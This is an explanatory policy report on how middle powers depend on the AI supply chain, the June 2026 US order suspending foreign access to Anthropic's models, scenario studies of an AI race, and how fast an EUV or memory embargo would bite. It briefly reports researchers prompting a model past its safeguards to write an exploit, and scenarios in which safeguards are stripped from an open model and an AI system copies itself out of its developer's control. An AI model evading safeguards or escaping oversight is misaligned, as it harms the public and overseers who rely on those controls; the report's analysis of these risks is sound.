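# Middle powers and supply-chain coalitions in the future of advanced AI

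## Who are the middle powers, and why do they fear being cut off from AI?

In AI politics, a middle power is a country with significant economic or technical power but no leading developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In practice, the term covers India and the advanced economies other than the United States and China. American and Chinese companies train almost all frontier models, but they depend on other countries to do so. The machines that print the best chips come from the Netherlands, most of those chips are made in Taiwan, and much of the memory in them comes from South Korea. Japan, Britain, Canada and India supply materials, researchers and paying customers.

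This split has started a debate about what such states could do together. They could withhold what they supply, or trade it for guaranteed access to the best models. They could also pool their compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), found a joint laboratory, or try to stop a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in practically every field. Most of these proposals stem from the worry that a state that rents its AI from abroad can suddenly lose access to it. This happened in June 2026 and lasted a little under three weeks.

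### Where to draw the line

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a country's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht for this usage.

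Economic weight is a poor guide to which countries can make a difference in AI. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) wants policymakers to stop judging countries by economic output or military spending and look instead at their place in the AI supply chain, from energy and raw materials through chips and cloud computing to data and talent. On this view, the Netherlands matters far more than its size suggests. Vietnam is also of interest because its government wants to raise the country's share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from one to eight percent in ten years.

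Schwab and colleagues use yet another criterion, which is whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer. They object that a test of economic advancement leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, a company headquartered there had by 30 July 2026 trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release their own models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute. All twenty jurisdictions in the study, including the European Union, must govern models from companies they can neither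 license nor tax.

Which test to use for middle powers depends on the coalition's purpose. A group that wants to write common rules for AI would want Brazil and Kenya as members. A group that wants to withhold chipmaking equipment needs the Netherlands and Japan, but not Brazil or Kenya. A test that requires both weight and the absence of a frontier developer excludes Kenya and includes India, although India contributes a large market and many engineers rather than a step in chipmaking that others depend on.

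### From design to data centre

Engineers lay out an AI chip's tens of billions of transistors with design software that comes mainly from the United States. Their design becomes a set of patterned plates called masks, and a lithography machine uses light to shrink each pattern onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

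Fabrication plants repeat this printing, along with etching and adding new material, for each layer of the chip, which takes months. The leading AI chips are overwhelmingly made in Taiwan. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM consists of vertical stacks of memory chips, most of them South Korean. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring, and the industry relies on Taiwan for this step too. The finished chips go into servers, which are housed in data centres. The United States has the largest share of these data centres.

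Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of these layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, and the use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly the same as a market with nine equal firms.

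That last number should not reassure a foreign government. The index measures concentration among companies, but a state can ban exports by all the companies on its soil. If every provider in that market were American or Chinese, a buyer in Seoul or Ottawa could have a dozen to choose from and still depend on two governments. The same index calculated by country would then be at least 2 × 50², or 5,000.

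### Chokepoints and leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave this kind of power its current name, "weaponized interdependence", in a 2019 article. Global networks of finance, data or production tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can use the network against others by watching what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or by shutting others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

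The idea that trade dependence creates political power is older than Farrell and Newman's work. Akimitsu traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1945 described how a large state draws the commerce of smaller partners towards itself and then exploits their dependence. Farrell and Newman wrote chiefly about the United States, but a state of any size can use the mechanism they describe if it holds the right position in a network, which is why it appeals to people who think about the Netherlands or South Korea.

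A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that others need, cannot soon replace and cannot easily work around. All three conditions must hold, so a dominant supplier with a competent rival one year behind can do little more than inconvenience its customers. The main danger for customers is losing the input altogether, rather than paying more for it. Akimitsu points out that an upstream input makes up such a small part of the final product's cost that even a steep price rise barely changes what the product costs.

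Leverage is the ability to change or constrain another state's decision, in this case by threatening to withhold something it needs. A state can host a chokepoint and still have very little leverage. Its threat may not be believable, or the other state may be able to retaliate more forcefully with tariffs. It may also lack final control over its own exports, since a US rule extends American export controls to many foreign goods made with American technology.

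Washington and Beijing also hold a chokepoint at the far end of the chain. Bilal Baloch, in a commentary for the Atlantic Council (2026), calls it jurisdictional, because a government that can give a developer legal orders also controls that developer's models, even when they run in another country. Chinese law gives Beijing equivalent control by requiring laboratories to register their models with the state before public release. Baloch somewhat overstates the point, which applies only to models that users reach over the internet on the owner's terms. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the working system), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them whatever the developer's government decides. The chokepoint's importance therefore depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones.

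### How much the two leaders hold

Estimates of the American and Chinese lead are rough and quickly become outdated. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, published by the research institute Epoch AI, put the American share of computing performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent as of March 2025. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the shares indicate only rough scale. For models, Stanford University's AI Index of 2025 counted 40 notable releases from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". By the stricter test of Schwab and colleagues, none of their twenty jurisdictions had a frontier developer at the end of July 2026.

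### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, had held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model lacked safeguards strong enough to stop people from using its hacking skills for attacks. In early April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to the model to search their own software for flaws. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security requirements. The original partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, named Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the national internet security agency among the new members. The expansion was good for allied governments because their power grids and phone networks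 would get the tool before attackers had anything similar.

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

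Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

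Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Commerce cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries including China and Russia. Nobody had used these grounds before to impose a licence requirement on all foreigners regardless of country, which put a Dutch hospital under the same rule as a Russian spy agency.

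It remains unclear whether foreign partners lost access at any point to Mythos Preview, the model that the Korean organisations had joined Project Glasswing to use. The order barred foreigners from two models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company said that its other models would stay available, which on a plain reading includes Mythos Preview. Yet Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the Korean side of Glasswing was at a halt on 14 June, while an official at the science ministry in Seoul said that the government was still investigating the facts.

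The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still pending in Congress. People who send questions to Fable 5 never see its weights or code. Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its replies (distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt machine-readable software, even though an engineer can, with time, reconstruct source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. These legal doubts offer foreign ministries little reassurance, because the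 letter took effect immediately and a lawsuit takes time.

The US government eased its restrictions in stages, starting with American organisations. In a second letter on 26 June, it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign staff of those partners and of Anthropic. The group consisted of over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable at that point (Fortune, 2026).

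OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day and gave them only to a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) says that Washington barred a public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) instead says that the company limited the release at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. OpenAI also objected to making this arrangement the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them".

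Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the wider group of partners in the US and abroad. The limit on OpenAI's models ended later, according to Winter-Levy.

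There are reasons not to worry much about the interruption. It was short, it arose from a dispute over one safeguard, and it affected American users as much as anyone else. Anthropic, which is an interested party, found in its own tests that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It had also predicted on 2 June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If so, losing access to one of them would soon matter less.

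I find the opposite reading more persuasive, at least for a government that has to plan years ahead.

Washington cut off access with a single letter, without notice and with no exception for allies. Users in the United States regained access before users abroad did. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, which gives officials a regular occasion to consider restricting access again. The episode proves that an American administration can cut off an ally, though not that it would do so on purpose. A country that waits for proof of intent will have no time left to build an alternative.

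Money alone does not free middle powers from dependence on foreign AI suppliers. Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, by Baloch's count, but the chips and frontier models they want to buy still come from the same two jurisdictions. Liu considers complete self-reliance an illusion for any middle power and recommends small coalitions of states whose strengths complement each other.

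### Carney at Davos

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, had made the political case for such coalitions five months before the cut-off. In a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said that the world order was going through a rupture rather than a transition, and that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and takes what it is offered. He urged middle powers to form coalitions that change with the issue.

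Carney said little about AI in the speech. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). He did not say what those democracies would do if a hegemon refused them access to AI.

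## What futures have been written in which middle powers matter?

What such a coalition could do about a cut-off depends on how the technology develops, and several research institutes have written scenarios to explore this. A scenario describes a possible future in detail without claiming that it will happen, and is most useful for finding out which assumptions a strategy relies on. These scenarios differ sharply on whether a country like the Netherlands or South Korea can change anything, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how fast AI develops, who the players are and what the leader still needs from others.

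### Four worlds from two variables

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, published a set of futures written for middle powers rather than for Washington. They sort the futures by how fast frontier models improve and by the frontier premium, their name for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Each variable can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds. They admit that the variables are not fully independent, because adding compute can produce fast progress that also favours the country with the most compute. The world may also move from one of the four to another.

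Fast progress and a large premium produce the scenario called Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds advanced systems that others cannot easily copy. The laboratories learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States keeps restricting chip exports, so its lead over China grows quickly. New models have hacking and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and security agencies push to limit who may use them. Allies may lobby for access for their government agencies, but the public cannot use any model close to the best.

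The United States gains most in this scenario. A middle power can do well if it supplies something American developers need, because cutting it off would then hurt those developers. A country that is affected by AI but supplies no part of it has little to trade.

The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their names fit the remaining combinations of the two variables fairly well, and those combinations suggest who would win and lose in each world.

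Tiered Access fits a future in which progress is slow and the premium is large. Washington would keep its lead but have less reason to fear each new model, so it could rank its customers instead of shutting them all out. Favoured allies would gain, while countries in the lower tiers would lose but have time to negotiate or build substitutes.

In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the premium is small. Almost any state can get a model close to the best, so the winners are the states whose companies, hospitals and ministries reorganise fastest. Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* is hopeful about middle powers here because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. But dangerous abilities spread just as easily. In one ending of Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios written for European policymakers, a research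 collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model without weakening it. Automated ransomware attacks then overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments. A country with poor cyber defences would lose in such a world even if it had free access to excellent AI.

Adopt for Advantage suits the remaining case, in which progress is slow and having the best model carries only a small premium. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues for a strategy of this kind, on the grounds that most uses, from manufacturing to shipping, need a model near the frontier rather than the best one. The Centre for Future Generations describes such a world in a scenario called Plateau. In it, developers run out of good training data, investors lose patience, and AI company shares collapse. Small models that run on phones and suit local languages spread anyway, and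 Europe builds on them.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider leverage at a chokepoint valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens the standing of middle powers. This is plausible even in worlds where the premium on leverage is small. Nobody can withhold a model that anyone can download, but the model still needs chips to run on, so the countries that help to make those chips keep their bargaining position. However, leverage protects them against much less in those worlds. The co-authors also argue that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But they picked Taiwan for its success and do not discuss governments that backed the wrong industry. A country without a chokepoint also cannot know today which component will be scarce in ten years.

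### A race that leaves only a choice of patron

*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, 2025) is much bleaker. It examines what happens if AI improves rapidly and states reach no agreement to prevent dangerous development. It argues that this future is easier to predict than most because one factor, access to AI capability, overwhelmingly determines the outcome.

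The argument starts from the automation of AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work that limits progress, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. Its lead can then only grow, until it is large enough to overpower all other actors, which is called a decisive strategic advantage. Both superpowers foresee this, so each puts the state's resources into a race to superintelligence.

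Amadori and colleagues expect the race to end in one of three ways. One side may win and dominate everyone else. Developers may lose control of their systems, leading to human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power. Or the side behind in the race may attack first. They think such an attack is likely if AI research is predictable or visible enough for that side to see that waiting means total defeat.

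A middle power in this model has little chance of winning the race and cannot force a superpower to stop by acting alone. It can still ally with one superpower and hope that its patron wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the patron has to avoid a devastating war, keep control of its AI and reach superintelligence first. Even if each of these had a two-in-three chance, given that the ones before it had happened, the chance of all three would be only 8 in 27, or about 30 percent. The middle power would then depend entirely on its patron's goodwill, and could not resist if the patron violated its sovereignty.

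The paper covers a plateau more briefly. If progress stops before AI can automate AI research, the paper no longer treats any one factor as decisive. It still describes dangers for middle powers, including mass manipulation of voters and new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Middle powers would also lose diplomatic influence if companies based in the superpowers automated large parts of their economies.

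The model shows at most that no middle power can stop the race alone, and some of the same authors have since drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence.

### Does AI capability decide everything?

Automating research does not by itself guarantee that a lead will keep growing. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, the leader is at first twice as capable, then four times, then more. If the doublings slow down, the follower catches up in relative terms. Automation produces the model's growing lead only if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Unequal compute would widen the gap further, while theft, distillation and staff moving between companies would narrow it.

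In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that middle powers will never catch up if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI can rapidly improve itself. He does not treat either condition as settled.

Countries that fail to catch up in AI can still have influence, because AI capability depends on chips, memory, electricity and people, and the leader gets some of these from abroad. In an interview carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of the research organisation RAND says he expects the great powers to find it harder than they hoped to turn an AI lead into geopolitical dominance, because they will still need inputs and markets that others control. But he also expects the gap between the great powers and emerging powers to widen,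 since no emerging power has the combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires.

How much middle powers matter also depends on what AI is good for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts a military paradigm with an economic one. If AI mainly wins wars, through hacking or by disabling an enemy's ability to strike back, a great power can keep its systems to itself and still get most of their value. If AI mainly raises production and speeds up research, the leader has to spread it through its own economy, and ideally through its allies' economies, to benefit from being ahead. Secrecy then costs the leader money, and foreign partners become useful again.

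History gives some support to the economic view. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for instance, was invented for commercial navigation and later transformed naval warfare. But those changes took decades, so other states had time to copy or adapt. The change that Amadori and colleagues describe would be too fast for that.

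Their assumption is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a race, when the leader already has the chips it needs and its AI is improving itself. It is much weaker for the earlier years, when the leader is still buying machines and memory from other countries.

### Four strategies for dependent states

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, offers four routes to what it calls sovereign AI, a state's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. It assumes that complete independence is out of reach and takes no position on which future is most likely.

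A state that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands did with ASML. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two areas and trade what they make there for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. They also need the power to block foreign takeovers. Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many saw the deal at the time as a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss.

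Alignment means committing to one superpower in exchange for access, security and lower costs. The paper's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up the aim of full technological independence and used its capital and energy to become the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. The paper calls it a valued partner rather than a vassal, but warns that the patron's priorities may change and recommends written agreements that specify when access may be suspended. The American order of June 2026, four months after the paper came out, shows why such a clause matters. Even a signed agreement may not help if the patron's domestic law lets it override the terms.

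Under a sharing strategy, states pool their money, rules and infrastructure. The European Union is the most developed case, with joint supercomputers and common AI legislation, although Chatham House does not expect it to become a frontier leader. Smaller groups may coordinate more easily. The Nordic countries could build data centres together, taking advantage of their cool climate, and the Gulf states could do the same with their energy supplies. The main benefit is defensive, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate or coerce a state that belongs to a group.

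Hedging means combining suppliers and keeping the ability to switch. Japan, for example, uses American chips and cloud services but also pays for Japanese-language models for its government. A hedging state needs skilled engineers and procurement rules that prevent suppliers from locking it in, and it may attract suspicion from all sides.

The Carnegie variables help compare these routes. Hedging depends on a small frontier premium, because a second supplier or an open model must be nearly as good to be a useful fallback. Specialisation still works when the premium is large, but it takes years to build, so fast progress favours countries that already have a speciality. Alignment is attractive when progress is fast and the premium is large, but that is also when the patron has most reason to break its promises. Sharing takes time to organise, so a group that starts after the first cut-off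 may be too late.

The economist Cristina Caffarra denies that the usual bargain for access produces any leverage. Under this bargain, European governments would offer American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return for access to their models. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) calls this a recipe for further capture and rejects the idea that frontier models are the source of all value. Her objection is strong against deals that place more American-owned infrastructure in Europe, because that infrastructure can deepen the dependence it is supposed to reduce. It applies less to a country that controls a component the Americans must buy.

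### Allies in AI 2027 and later stories

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known story of a fast AI race. Its main characters are a fictional American company, the US government and China. America's allies learn of the crucial advances late. The company has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but takes this to cover only public releases, so Britain does not learn what the company is using internally. After this leaks, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with no decisive effect. Taiwan matters mostly because it makes chips and China might attack it.

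The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has been preparing a successor called *AI 2030*. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a story centred on Europe, already uses the project's newer compute projections. The accompanying *Compute Forecast* projects that, if Europe stays on its current course, it will host only about 3 to 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of the decade, against roughly 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

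Europe 2031 describes a series of missed chances to bargain. In 2028 Washington forces the Dutch to stop exporting ASML's older machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. A year later the United States rations access to frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier. American cloud companies halve Europe's compute. The EU considers using its strongest trade weapon, but too few member states vote for it. By 2031 ASML is Europe's only remaining leverage, and the White House issues an ultimatum to take control of the company. The plot summary ends with a choice between becoming an American protectorate, handing the future to China or withering in isolation.

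The authors want the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea well before that point. The coalition would use its members' positions in the supply chain to secure access or demand safer models, and could mediate between Washington and Beijing. Since the authors wrote the plot to support this advice, Europe's collapse in the story is not independent evidence for the coalition. The order of events is still instructive, because the Netherlands gives up its leverage over exports to China a year before Europe needs something to trade.

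The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its scenarios two endings. In Big AI, five American companies dominate and quarrel with Brussels over regulation. In the first ending, Europe has finished a large computing centre and trained a competitive model of its own. Only one of the five companies leaves the EU, and European users can switch. In the second ending, Europe has no good substitute. Two companies suspend their services early, and the other three begin to pause theirs when Brussels refuses to weaken its rules. The threat to leave is much the same in both endings, but Europe's options depend on whether it built an alternative beforehand.

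Another of the Centre's scenarios, Diplomacy, gives the middle powers a different role. Britain and Canada convene a security summit in September 2026, and Chinese researchers who attend help found a working group on verifying future treaties. After an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control, governments set up a global institute in London, and the European Commission pledges 35 percent of its new computing centres' capacity to safety research. These efforts give the superpowers methods and meeting places. But when a leading company calls for a halt to development, the American and Chinese leaders agree between themselves, over a hotline, to restrict the release of stronger models while allowing both countries to keep building them.

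Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, used an expert workshop in May 2025 to help write several scenarios, which it calls "plausible tomorrows". In *Plausible tomorrow 2*, the Netherlands and some Gulf states own closed models that are second-tier but competitive, though a promising start-up then faces a hostile takeover bid from Google's parent company. In *Plausible tomorrow 3*, Europe depends on foreign systems, capital and skilled workers leave, and even ASML is struggling. Few other scenarios consider that a chokepoint company might decline, yet a company that loses its engineers and investors can lose its monopoly without any ultimatum from Washington.

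RAND's work mostly concerns what the United States should expect and do. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduced eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. According to a summary carried by Geopolitic.ro (2025), in "Cold War 2" decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, while in "The New '90s" centralised development strengthens America and leaves others trailing. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development after a large-scale malfunction. Of these three scenarios, only the last gives other countries an obvious part in the outcome.

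| Source | Speed assumed | Who acts | What middle powers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter-Levy | Varies by world | Washington, AI companies, individual middle powers | Terms of access, if they hold a chokepoint; adoption at home |
| Amadori and colleagues | Fast, with a plateau as a side case | The two superpowers | Which patron to back |
| Chatham House | None chosen | Middle powers, alone or in groups | The form and degree of their dependence |
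| *AI 2027* | Very fast | One American company, Washington, Beijing | Almost nothing |
| Juijn and colleagues | Fast | Washington, Beijing, American companies, a divided EU | Access and safety terms, if they organise early |
| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | Slow | Many developers and users | Local models, adoption, cyber defence |
| Centre for Future Generations, Big AI | Steady | Five American companies, Washington, Brussels | Whether a substitute exists when companies leave |
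| Centre for Future Generations, Diplomacy | Fast | Washington, Beijing, London, AI companies | Summits, safety research, verification |
| Clingendael, dependency scenario | Rapid automation | Foreign AI companies and states | Little, once skills and capital have left |
| RAND, the three scenarios above | AGI in sight or achieved | Mainly the United States and its rivals | Little, except in a worldwide halt |

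### How middle powers drop out of the story

Some models of the AGI race leave out middle powers. One RAND study describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The players are the United States and China, each of which can race or hold back, and no third country has a move.

Adding a supplier to the game can change its result. Suppose that a country gets 5 points if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Racing is always worth more, by 2 points if the rival holds back and by 1 if it races. If a group of suppliers could deduct more than 2 points from each side for racing, holding back would become the better choice whatever the rival did. A two-player game excludes this possibility, though the example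 does not show that any coalition could impose such a penalty, or that it would be as large for Beijing as for Washington.

The sponsor's question can have the same effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated US National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis for American national or economic security. This is reasonable preparation for American officials, but an ally's own options get little attention because the ally is part of the problem that Washington has to manage.

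A third assumption is that the leader no longer needs new supplies. A supplier that stops deliveries can significantly delay a leader that still has to expand its computing power several times over, but it has acted too late if the final stage of the race runs on chips already installed in data centres. Few short accounts of a race specify how much of the necessary hardware already exists, although Dutch and Korean power depends on it.

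A shortage of compute can also make foreign customers unimportant. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, argues in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that EU regulation relies on American companies not wanting to lose European customers. If compute becomes very scarce, a company can sell all it has elsewhere, so it has little reason to accept European rules. A glut of compute would make those customers valuable again.

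Many stories also treat a country outside both camps as weak by definition. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* asks whether the reverse is usually true of middle powers, since a state on working terms with both rivals can sometimes profit from their competition. A country can play Washington off against Beijing over AI only if Chinese models are close to American ones, or if it wants something else from China badly enough. In Chokepoint World, where the American lead keeps growing, that option steadily loses value.

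## How fast would withholding machines or memory hurt, and how soon could they be replaced?

Suppliers that jointly halt deliveries can delay an AI leader only from when production of new AI chips starts to fall until another producer fills the gap. This timing varies widely by input. Withholding lithography machines takes more than a year to reduce chip output, whereas withholding memory reduces it as soon as buyers run out of stock.

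### New EUV machines

ASML charges about €240 million for each EUV machine. It delivered only 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) plans capacity for about 65 of its standard type in 2026 and 30 percent more, or roughly 85, in 2027. It is studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. The company still expects demand to exceed its output in both years, and some customers already want to order for 2030, so hardly any chipmaker can have spare machines in storage.

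An embargo on new lithography machines would work slowly because the old ones would keep running. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Chips from a new production line also go on sale over a year after the machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and a silicon wafer alone can spend up to six months in the plant. If the Dutch government stopped exports in January 2027, the world would still make almost as many AI chips that year as planned.

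The loss in later years depends on the size of the existing fleet. Customers were using about 100 EUV machines in mid-2021, according to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of a company talk. If ASML had then delivered 44 a year, the fleet would have reached about 300 by the end of 2025. Rallies' *ASML’s Installed Base Management Surges on 2025 System Upgrades and EUV Demand*, a page for investors, gives the fleet size only as "more than 200". With 65 more machines in 2026, the 85 planned for 2027 would enlarge the fleet by 23 to 32 percent. A one-year embargo would prevent roughly that much growth, with most of the loss coming in 2028.

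Chipmakers could offset part of the loss of new machines by upgrading the ones they have. ASML's current standard lithography machine processes 37 percent more wafers per hour than its predecessor, and the company has upgraded machines already in customers' plants to the same specification. Such upgrades add capacity much sooner than new machines or new plants do, according to Tom's Hardware. An embargo that covered only complete machines would still allow them.

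A bigger difficulty for the Dutch is that an embargo on exports to the United States would miss most of the machines that matter to American AI developers. American companies design most of the leading AI chips but have them made abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan bought 32 percent of ASML's equipment by value and South Korea 31 percent, while the United States bought 13 percent. To reach the machines that make these chips, the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan and South Korea, which any supplier coalition would want as members.

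### Servicing, mirrors and lasers

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Each hit creates a burst of plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which a mirror called the collector gathers. The tin also splatters and dirties the inside of the machine. According to Chen's summary, the collector's performance in 2021 fell by 10 percent after about 46 days of continuous pulses. Newer designs may do better, but an EUV machine cannot run for long without cleaning and new parts.

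According to its *Customer support*, ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff to keep its systems running day and night. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that engineers stationed at the plant constantly calibrate the tools and swap parts. Some experts it cites think China's advanced chipmaking tools would stop working within a year without help from their Dutch and Japanese makers. In *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, TrendForce expects a ban on maintenance to have a more lasting effect than a ban on new equipment, because outside firms would struggle to replace precision components and proprietary software.

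ChinaTalk itself says the plants probably would not stop so soon. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, mostly hire local engineers in China, who could keep fixing the same machines for a new employer at higher pay. Parts would be harder to find, but unauthorised vendors already sell copies of some components, and a Beijing company might supply replacement lasers for the older machines.

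These arguments concern the deep ultraviolet machines in Chinese plants, because China has no commercial EUV machines. A service ban on EUV would probably hurt more. Engineers in Taiwan or Arizona could also change employers, but they would have no other supplier for the mirrors. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the German company Zeiss supplies the optics, and Trumpf, also German, supplies the lasers and amplifiers. In an interview published by Trumpf, the company's engineers credit fast service and a steady flow of spare parts for getting laser breakdowns fixed. The interview gives the laser's availability as over 99 percent.

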